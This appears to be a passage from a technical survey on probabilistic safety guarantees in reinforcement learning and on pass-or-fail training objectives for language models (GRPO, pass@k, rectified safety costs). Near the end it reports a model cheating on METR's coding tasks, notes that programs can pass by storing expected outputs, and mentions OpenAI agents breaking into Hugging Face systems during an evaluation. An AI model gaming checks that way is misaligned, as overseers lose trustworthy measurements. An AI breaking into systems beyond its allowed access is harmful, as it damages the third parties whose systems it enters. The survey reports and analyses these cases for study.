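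D and C are hard to measure in practice, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues' program uses the difference between the highest and lowest values it has estimated so far as the penalty. They tested it on a simulated robot that steers towards a goal among hazards, with each run ending at the first collision. Three established algorithms, two of them with explicit constraints, learned to collect reward quickly but often crashed. The new program crashed far less but earned less reward. The researchers acknowledge that its policies are very cautious because every forbidden state counts as equally bad, and they remark that breaking a vase should not weigh as much as hitting a baby. When the penalty is above the threshold, the robot also accepts any delay for a slightly lower risk, as it would under an infinite penalty.

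### A value function for arriving safely

Pan and colleagues leave the penalty out and set a required reach-avoid probability p. Their robot looks for the cheapest policy that meets it, and has to learn the probability from experience because it does not know the model. One way to do this is to learn a function v that is 1 at the goal, 0 in a forbidden state, and everywhere else

v(x) = γ × the average of v(x′),

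where x′ is the next state. Without γ, this would be the equation for the reach-avoid probability. A factor just below 1 rules out false solutions like those in the gambler's game, and it means that a success after T steps counts for only γ^T. The function v is therefore never higher than the true probability. But it is slow to learn, because the robot receives no signal until it first reaches the goal by chance.

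The new recursion is

V(x) = max{h(x), min{g(x), γ × the average of V(x′)}}.

Lower values of V are better. The function h equals M, a fixed positive number, in forbidden states and −M everywhere else. The function g equals −M at the goal and is positive everywhere else. V is therefore −M at the goal and M in forbidden states. In any other state, V is the discounted average of V over the possible next states, capped at g. The designer can make g vary between states, for example with the distance to the goal, to give the robot a measure of progress even when its prospects are poor.

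Pan and colleagues prove that if V(x) is negative, the reach-avoid probability from x is at least −V(x)/M. This bound can be very loose. Suppose the vehicle needs exactly 100 steps and then reaches the dock with probability 0.96 or hits someone with probability 0.04. At γ = 0.99, a reward or loss after 100 steps is multiplied by about 0.366, so the lower bound −V/M is 0.366 × (0.96 − 0.04), or about 0.34, although the true probability of success is 0.96.

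To correct for this, the algorithm divides by the average of γ^T over successful runs. In the example, this gives 0.34/0.366, or 0.92. With exact numbers, the quotient would still be a lower bound, but the algorithm estimates both parts with neural networks, and a small error in the divisor can push the result above the true probability. Pan and colleagues write that the corrected estimate is "not a certified probability bound". The algorithm mainly reduces cost in states where this estimate is at least p, and tries to raise the chance of success in the others. Pan and colleagues prove that learning converges to a local optimum of this substitute problem, which does not guarantee that the final policy meets the original requirement.

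They tested the method in a physics simulator on three tasks without randomness (a robot driving to a location, an aircraft and a pendulum) and two with 10% noise in the actions (a one-legged hopper and a two-legged runner). The table compares the two recursions after the same amount of training:

| Task | Runs that reach the goal, older recursion | New recursion |
|---|---|---|
| Runner, with noise | 44% | 80% |
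| Hopper, with noise | 32% | 94% |
| Driving to a location | 45% | 78% |
| Aircraft | 47% | 88% |

In a test with equal training, the new method reached the goal in 78% of runs on the driving task and 89% on the aircraft task. RC-PPO, an earlier reach-avoid method for problems without randomness, reached it in 62% and 74%. The other baselines were three algorithms that keep expected or worst-case cost within a budget and one that adds reward and penalties with fixed weights. Pan and colleagues report that their method generally had lower costs and similar or higher success rates. However, they set the constrained algorithms' budget at the average cost their own method had achieved, which is a demanding target for methods that need a budget in advance.

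The best of these robots fails in about one run in twenty, and the driving robot fails in more than one in five without noise. The success rates do not distinguish collisions from failures to arrive. The experiments set the required probability at only 0.5, which would allow collisions in half of all runs. On the hopper task, the robot hardly moved when p was 0. Values of p between 0.1 and 0.7 produced high success rates at moderate cost, while values of 0.8 and above raised the cost sharply for little extra success.

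### An allowance of 5%

A shield is a component that removes actions which would break a stated safety requirement. The first shields for reinforcement learning, in 2018, enforced absolute prohibitions. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to a limit on the probability of ever entering a forbidden state. The shield works as follows:

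1. It computes β(s), the lowest achievable probability of ever entering a forbidden state from each state s, or a number slightly above it.
2. It adds a risk allowance q to the state. The robot starts with the full limit, say 0.05.
3. With each action, the robot also chooses an allowance for every possible next state. The average of these, weighted by the chance of each state, may not exceed q, and no allowance may be lower than β for its state.
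4. The shield removes every choice that breaks these rules, and the robot learns to maximise reward with what is left.

Suppose the robot has to get over two crossings and can take each one fast or slowly. At the first, going fast causes a collision with probability 0.02 and going slowly is free of risk. At the second, the probabilities are 0.04 and 0.01. A forbidden state has β = 1, so a collision always uses up an allowance of 1. If the robot goes fast at the first crossing and then has an allowance of q′ left if it gets across, the rule is

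0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × q′ ≤ 0.05,

so q′ is at most 0.0306.

| First crossing | Allowance left | Fast at the second crossing? | Highest total risk without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.0306 | Removed, since it needs 0.04 | 0.0298 |
| Slow | 0.05 | Allowed | 0.04 |

Going fast at both crossings would carry a total risk of 0.0592. However, after a fast first crossing, the shield allows the robot to go fast at the second with probability 0.687, which brings the total risk to exactly 0.05.

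The robot can also divide its allowance unevenly. Suppose that after a fast first crossing it reaches either a main road or a side street, with equal chance, and faces the same choice between a risk of 0.04 and a risk of 0.01 at both. If it reserves the minimum of 0.01 for the side street, it has up to 0.051 for the main road. It can therefore go fast on the main road, where it may save more time, for a total risk of 0.0445.

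The allowance can never rise on average, so its expected value after any number of steps is at most 0.05. It equals 1 in every run that has entered a forbidden state, so at most 5% of runs can have done so. The second rule keeps the robot from reaching a state where even the safest action would exceed its allowance. None of this depends on what the robot has learned, so the limit also applies during training.

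Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield on six simulated tasks with limits between 0.1% and 5%. In one, the forbidden event was a media server using its fast setting more than 20 times in 40 steps. The largest task was a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 states, not counting the coins, which the shield ignored because they don't affect safety. The shielded robots stayed within the limits throughout training and earned close to the highest possible reward on the four grid-world tasks. Two standard constrained algorithms also learned to stay within the limits but earned much less. On a task with a bridge over lava, plain PPO learned faster than the shielded version because it headed straight for the goal and ignored the lava.

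The shield requires exact knowledge of the safety dynamics, the probabilities that determine whether an action leads towards a forbidden state. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call this assumption strong, though common in work on shields. The shield also does not enforce the liveness demand. A robot that waits forever in front of the first crossing keeps its allowance, and only the reward gives it an incentive to cross.

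### Falling back on a backup policy

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a simpler shield. The robot learns a task policy for earning reward and a backup policy only for avoiding forbidden states. Before each action, the shield estimates the probability that the robot will enter a forbidden state if it takes the proposed action and then follows the backup policy. If this probability is below the limit for that step, the robot takes the proposed action; otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action. The limits for all the steps add up to at most ε, the risk allowed for the whole run.

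By their theorem, the total risk is then at most ε, provided that the backup policy alone would keep it below ε from the start. This condition is too weak. Suppose ε is 0.05 and a run has two steps, each with a limit of 0.025. The first step has an unavoidable risk of 0.045, and the second offers a choice between no risk and a risk of 0.024. The backup policy has a total risk of 0.045, so it meets the condition. At the first step the shield switches to the backup policy, which still incurs the risk of 0.045. At the second it allows the risk of 0.024, for a total of about 0.068. Goodall and Belardinelli also describe a more practical scheme that subtracts the immediate risk of each step from what remains of ε. This leaves about 0.005 after the first step, so the shield blocks the risk of 0.024.

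They compared the version of their shield that knows all the probabilities with the allowance method:

| Task | Required safety | Backup shield: safety | Backup shield: reward | Allowance shield: safety | Allowance shield: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media server | 0.96 | 0.951 | −21.4 | 0.990 | −26.0 |
| Bridge | 0.95 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.933 |
| Coloured zones with bombs | 0.99 | 0.997 | 26.3 | 0.985 | 19.0 |
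| Small Pac-Man | 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.993 | 0.966 |

The backup shield earned more reward on every task. In theory, the allowance method can achieve the highest reward within the limit, but the robot has to choose an allowance for every possible next state, which makes learning harder. Each shield fell short of the required safety on one task, by about as much as the measurement error.

Other versions of the backup shield estimate the probabilities from experience. In the video game Seaquest, a submarine has to rescue divers and surface before its oxygen runs out. One requirement was to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The deadline turns arrival into a safety property, so the shield could enforce a kind of arrival. The shielded player scored higher than the other methods tested and had a low rate of violations, but the guarantee depends on the accuracy of its learned model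 of the game.

### Errors in the model

Every probability in the two-crossing example came from a model. *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* (Delage and Mannor, 2010) points out that people usually estimate these numbers from data, so a policy's real performance often differs considerably from the prediction. Suppose engineers observed two collisions in 100 fast crossings and entered a risk of 0.02 in the shield. The true risk could easily be higher, since its 95% upper confidence bound is about 0.062, which is more than the whole allowance of 0.05.

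Optimisation makes such errors worse because it favours actions whose risk has been underestimated. Suppose a town has ten crossings, each with a true collision risk of 0.02 per passage, and engineers observe 100 passages at each. The chance that at least one crossing shows no collisions is 76%. In that case, a planner that minimises estimated risk picks a crossing with an estimated risk of zero.

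Delage and Mannor propose ranking policies by a percentile over possible models. For example, one can score each policy by the expected reward it meets or exceeds in 95% of the models, weighted by their plausibility given the data, and choose the policy with the highest score. This 95% describes the engineers' uncertainty about the world, whereas the quantiles in Xia and Pan's work describe chance within a model that they treat as known. A robot's collision risk can be below 5% in the best-fitting model and above 5% in many others that fit almost as well.

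Small errors also accumulate over time. An extra risk of one in a thousand per step adds almost 5 percentage points over 50 steps. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore require the error in each transition probability to shrink as the shield looks further ahead. If it looks ten steps ahead and tolerates a total error of 0.01, the error for each action can be at most 0.001. For a problem with 100 states, their formula then gives on the order of 100 million observations of every action in every state, ignoring a logarithmic factor and an unspecified constant.

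With no time limit, even a tiny error in the model can completely change the predicted result. Littman and colleagues consider a robot that must stay in a good state forever. If an action keeps it there with probability 1 at each step, the robot succeeds, but if the probability is 0.9999, the robot is certain to fail eventually. No finite number of trials can reliably distinguish the two cases. Littman and colleagues suggest letting the requirement expire with a fixed probability at each step. If that probability is 0.1, the imperfect action succeeds about 99.9% of the time, so a small error in the model causes only a small error in the result.

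### Three hundred runs without a crash

Engineers can also test the finished robot without relying on a model. Suppose it completes 300 independent runs without a crash. If its true crash rate were f, the chance of this result would be (1 − f)^300, which is 5% when f is about 0.0099. The test therefore supports an upper limit of about 1% on the crash rate, at 95% confidence. In general, n runs without a crash support an upper limit of about 3/n, so a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 runs and a limit of one in a million requires about three million. A single crash in 300 runs would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%.

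The confidence level means that a robot with a crash rate of 1% or more would pass the test at most about 5% of the time. A pass is weaker evidence if engineers test many robots and report only the successes. If ten versions all crash in 1% of runs, the chance that at least one of them passes is about 40%. Engineers who change the robot after a crash and test it again face the same problem, unless they fix the number of attempts in advance and allow for it in the calculation.

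The runs must also be independent and take place in conditions like those in which the robot will operate. Three hundred trips past the same empty square on dry afternoons provide little evidence about a crowded square or an icy road. Runs in a simulator support a claim only about the simulator, whose collision probabilities may be wrong.

Engineers working on a reach-avoid problem have to record collisions and failures to arrive separately. Suppose 15 of the 300 robots hit no one but did not reach the door, and the other 285 arrived without a collision. The estimated reach-avoid probability is 95%, but the 15 failures do not count towards the 1% limit, which applies only to collisions. The engineers also have to stop each run at some deadline, so they are estimating the probability of arriving by that time.

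## Language models trained on pass-or-fail checks

Developers of language models use pass-or-fail tests during training. They give the model a prompt, such as a maths problem, and it writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An automatic checker then returns 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails, and training changes the model to raise the average result. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, describes three kinds of checker. One compares the final answer with a known solution, one runs code against a set of tests, and one checks a simple rule, such as whether the answer has the required format.

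Writing an answer is an MDP in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the only reward is 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail, given at the end. The expected reward for a single prompt is therefore the probability of passing, as in the gambler's game, so the two objectives are the same.

### Nine tests out of ten

The two objectives can again favour different policies if the checker gives partial credit. Suppose a coding task has ten tests. One policy always writes a program that passes nine of them. Another writes a program that passes all ten with probability 0.6 and none with probability 0.4.

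| | Always nine | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of tests passed | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Chance of passing all ten | 0 | 0.6 |

A developer who rewards the share of tests passed can end up with a program that never passes all of them. But partial credit helps early in training, when no program passes every test and a strict checker would score them all zero. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) used the share of tests passed as the reward in its coding experiments.

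### An easy prompt and a hard one

Even with a strict checker, a choice of objective returns when there are several prompts, because training that helps with one may not help with another. Suppose a model passes an easy prompt with probability 0.90 and a hard one with probability 0.01. A developer can raise the easy one to 0.95 or the hard one to 0.05. The table shows the gain under four ways of scoring a pass rate p:

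| Score for each prompt | Easy: 0.90 to 0.95 | Hard: 0.01 to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, p | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 2 arcsin √p | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Natural logarithm, log p | 0.05 | 1.61 |
| At least one pass in eight tries | almost 0 | 0.26 |

Only the plain pass rate favours the easy prompt. With eight tries, the model is already almost certain to pass the easy prompt, while its chance of passing the hard one rises from 0.08 to 0.34.

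Maximising the average logarithm of the pass rates is a probabilistic goal with a target of full marks. Let X be the number of correct answers when the model tries each prompt once, independently. The sum of the pass rates is E[X]. The sum of their logarithms is the logarithm of their product, which is the probability of answering every prompt correctly. In the example, improving the easy prompt raises that probability from 0.009 to 0.0095, while improving the hard one raises it to 0.045. If the target is at least one correct answer, improving the easy prompt is again better, since it raises the probability of reaching the target from 0.901 to 0.9505, compared with 0.905 for the hard one.

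### What each algorithm maximises

Developers do not always choose among these scores deliberately. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several popular algorithms follow the same loop and differ only in the third step:

1. Pick a prompt.
2. Sample several answers from the model.
3. Give each answer a weight based on the checker's results.
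4. Adjust the model to make answers with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely.

Davis and Recht prove that the weights an algorithm gives to sampled answers also determine its objective, though designers usually justify them as a way to reduce random noise in training. Suppose the model writes 16 answers to a prompt and two are correct. REINFORCE, the oldest of these algorithms, gives each correct answer a weight of 1/16 and ignores the others, which maximises the pass rate itself. A form of rejection sampling divides by the number of correct answers instead, so each gets a weight of 1/2, which approximately maximises the logarithm of the pass rate.

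Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, takes each answer's result, subtracts the average for answers to the same prompt, and divides by the standard deviation. If two of 16 answers are correct, each correct one gets about 2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4, before averaging over the answers. If 14 are correct, the values are about 0.4 and −2.6. Mroueh observes that GRPO mainly reinforces successes on hard prompts and penalises failures on easy ones. Its objective is close to 2 arcsin √p, where p is the probability of a correct answer.

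The slope of each score shows how much emphasis training puts on a small improvement at a given pass rate:

| Objective | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Logarithm | 100 | 2 | 1 |
| At least one pass in eight tries | 7.5 | 0.06 | almost 0 |

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these transforms to the plain pass rate. If a model could reach a pass rate of 1 on every prompt, all the objectives would have the same solution. They compare choosing an objective to choosing between two standard loss functions for classifiers, where the better choice depends on the task.

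Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, argue for the logarithm. They start from the expansion

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …],

where (1 − p)^k is the chance that k independent answers all fail. Ordinary training on the pass rate keeps only the first term. At p = 0.9 that is a good approximation, −0.10 instead of −0.105, but at p = 0.01 it gives −0.99 instead of −4.61. Dividing by the number of correct answers among N samples maximises the first N terms. Drawing more samples therefore brings the objective closer to the logarithm, whereas in REINFORCE it only reduces noise. Davis and Recht had derived the same objective for rejection sampling a few months earlier, so the two papers agree on the mathematics and disagree about whether it matters. *RL2ML* (2026) extends the idea to other objectives between the pass rate and its logarithm.

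The experiments suggest that it does matter when training is limited. Tajwar and colleagues trained a small network on a million mazes. Their method with four attempts per maze beat a standard method for maximising the pass rate with 128 attempts. They also trained two language models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on about 50,000 maths problems. Their method matched or beat GRPO on single answers in four tests. When a perfect checker picked out correct answers, GRPO needed between 2.3 and 19.2 times as many samples to get the same result.

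When a smaller model was trained repeatedly on one fixed set of problems, GRPO's performance peaked after about ten passes through the data, and the new method overtook it only after about thirty. The models are also small, and the method requires pass-or-fail rewards. These findings don't contradict Davis and Recht, who allow that the transform may affect the course of training, but they weaken the comparison with classifiers that end up with similar results.

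### When training stops short of the maximum

Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, so training does not simply maximise the pass rate. Mroueh works out the effect for an idealised version of GRPO. Write the odds of passing as p/(1 − p). Leaving out a small stabilising constant, each round of training gives

new odds = original odds × exp(1/(β√(p(1 − p)))),

where p is the pass rate after the previous round and β is the strength of the penalty. If the original pass rate is 0.2 and β is 2, the pass rate rises to 0.47, falls to about 0.41 and stays there. Mroueh proves that any such resting point lies above the original pass rate, unless the model started at 0 or 1. A model that never solves a problem gets no signal from it, so its pass rate stays at zero. Davis and Recht make the same point about all these algorithms.

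In Mroueh's experiment, a model with half a billion parameters improved from 21% to 37.5% on a test of school maths problems. Its pass rate hardly changed on problems it never solved at the start. With the weak penalty used (β = 0.1), the formula predicts near-certain success on any problem the model initially solved even once in 50 tries. The measured pass rates moved towards the predicted ones but did not reach them, which Mroueh attributes to statistical and computational errors.

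### Eight tries

*Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) argues that rewarding answers one at a time does not match how people use language models, because they often ask several times and look for one good answer. The usual measure of this is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

On a single prompt, pass@k rises with the pass rate p, so the same policy is best for every k. When pass@k is averaged over several prompts, the best policy can depend on k. A model with pass rates of 0.9 and 0 on two prompts has an average pass@1 of 0.45 and an average pass@8 of 0.50. A model with a pass rate of 0.4 on both has a lower average pass@1, 0.40, but a higher average pass@8, 0.98.

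Walder and Karkhanis train directly on pass@k by giving some credit to wrong answers that appear alongside correct ones. Suppose k is 8 and the model writes 16 answers. If only one is correct, it gets a credit of 0.5 and each wrong answer gets 0.23. If eight are correct, a random eight of the 16 would almost certainly include a correct one, so right and wrong answers get almost the same credit and the prompt has hardly any influence on training.

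They compared training for one try with training for eight on two models, Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B:

| Model and test | pass@1, trained for one try | pass@1, trained for eight | pass@8, trained for one try | pass@8, trained for eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2, maths | 22.2% | 20.7% | 37.1% | 42.6% |
| Gemma2, coding | 37.7% | 35.8% | 55.1% | 65.6% |
| Llama3.1, maths | 51.2% | 48.6% | 55.4% | 59.0% |
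| Llama3.1, coding | 67.4% | 63.6% | 71.1% | 76.8% |

Each model did best at the number of tries it had trained for. The losses on single answers were small, and for Gemma2 on maths the difference was only about twice its standard error over three training runs. Walder and Karkhanis also trained first for eight tries and then for one, which raised pass@k without lowering pass@1.

On a set of hard visual puzzles, training for eight tries improved single answers too. Gemma2's pass@1 on new puzzles was 2% after ordinary training and 27% after training for eight tries. Ordinary training had stalled, and the model had found a correct answer to only 12% of the training puzzles throughout, compared with 84% when trained for eight tries. A developer who cares only about pass@1 may therefore do better, at least for a while, by training for several tries. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*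 (2026) criticises Walder and Karkhanis's estimators because they can overstate the advantage of an answer, and proposes a correction.

With graded scores, the number of tries can change the best policy even for a single prompt. In Walder and Karkhanis's toy example, the model outputs a chosen centre plus some random error. The reward is the square of the output if it lies between 0 and 1, and zero otherwise. With one try, the best centre is well below 1, because any output above 1 earns nothing. When the model gets many tries and only the best one counts, the best centre is closer to 1.

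Researchers disagree about whether ordinary training on the pass rate reduces pass@k. Tajwar and colleagues found that GRPO lowered it below the original model's when k was large, and they suspect GRPO's heavy emphasis on very easy prompts contributes to this. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports no such loss after training one of the same models with GRPO. Pass@1 rose from 19.2% to 42.6% and pass@32 from 62.7% to 69.4%. However, this was a single training run with k no higher than 32, and the gain shrank from 23 points at k = 1 to 7 at k = 32, so a loss at larger k remains possible.

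A high pass@k is useful only to someone who can recognise the correct answer. A programmer with a full set of tests can run eight generated programs and keep the one that works. A patient who receives eight different diagnoses cannot tell which one is correct, so a high pass@1 is more useful to them.

### What a pass leaves open

A pass shows only that an answer satisfied the checker. A maths checker that tests only the final number gives full reward to a correct answer with faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore defines correct reasoning separately from correct answers, but it argues that rewarding correct answers also encourages correct reasoning. A program can also pass every test by storing the expected outputs. Unless the reward penalises effort, it does not limit what a model does to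 pass.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, encountered this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks to estimate its "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software (METR, 2026).

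METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6's time horizon was about 11.3 hours under this rule, but more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. R&D World reports that excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which its tasks give reliable results. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication because METR had received sensitive information.

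Each calculation used the same model and runs, but changing the definition of success increased the estimate more than twentyfold. If a developer trained a model with a checker that missed the cheating, the cheating runs would earn full reward and training would make them more common. In August 2026, METR also reported on an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation.

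How long a task a model can handle also depends on the success rate required. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR's May 2026 estimates were at least 16 hours at 50% success and about 3 hours at 80%, less than a fifth as long. The 80% is an average over tasks, so a model that always completes four tasks out of five and never completes the fifth has the same success rate as one that completes each of them 80% of the time.

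### Safe on average

Averages over prompts can hide unsafe answers in the same way. Developers often train one model to score how helpful an answer is and another to score its harmfulness, or cost, where a cost of zero or less counts as safe. They then maximise average helpfulness while keeping the average cost at or below zero. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two prompts, whose answers have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the limit even though the second answer is unsafe. Peng and colleagues call this "safety compensation".

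The proposed remedy is to replace each cost C with max(C, 0) before averaging. A very safe answer then counts as zero and cannot offset an unsafe one, so the average in the example becomes 2.5. The average can be zero only if the model practically never gives an unsafe answer to any prompt. Training adjusts the model for helpfulness alone when an answer is safe, and for both helpfulness and cost when it is not. The weight on cost grows with each violation, up to a fixed maximum.

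Peng and colleagues compared this with SafeRLHF, which limits the average cost:

| Model | Training | Average cost | Safe answers, cost model | Safe answers, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Before safety training | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| | SafeRLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| | Rectified costs | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Before safety training | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
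| | SafeRLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| | Rectified costs | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

After SafeRLHF, the Llama model's average cost was well below the limit, yet almost a quarter of its answers were unsafe. Training with rectified costs reduced that share to less than a tenth. It also slightly increased average helpfulness for both models, while SafeRLHF lowered it.

The cost model's percentages probably make both methods look safer than they are, because the same model guided the training. GPT-4 judged answers to a different selection of prompts and rated far more of them unsafe, but it ranked the methods the same way. It still rated more than a quarter of the answers unsafe after training with rectified costs, so the training did not achieve its aim of making every answer safe.

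The average of the rectified costs is still an expected cost, not the probability of an unsafe answer. To limit that probability, a developer would have to assign a cost of 1 to each violation, as Ono and colleagues did for the lander. To protect users who ask a particular question, the developer would also have to apply the limit to each prompt separately.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) keeps the limit on the average. It also uses a rectified penalty but averages before rectifying, so in the two-prompt example the penalty is max(−2.5, 0) = 0 despite the unsafe answer. The paper argues that enforcing safety on every answer would mean optimising against the worst possible response, which makes training brittle. This is a fair objection to an absolute requirement, but Peng and colleagues' algorithm avoids the problem by penalising only the violations it finds in sampled answers. It therefore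 gives no guarantee about the other answers.

Checking a limit for each prompt would also take many samples. If each prompt needs about 300 answers without a violation, like the robot's 300 test runs, then 1,000 prompts need 300,000 answers. Users will still ask questions that are not among those 1,000 prompts.
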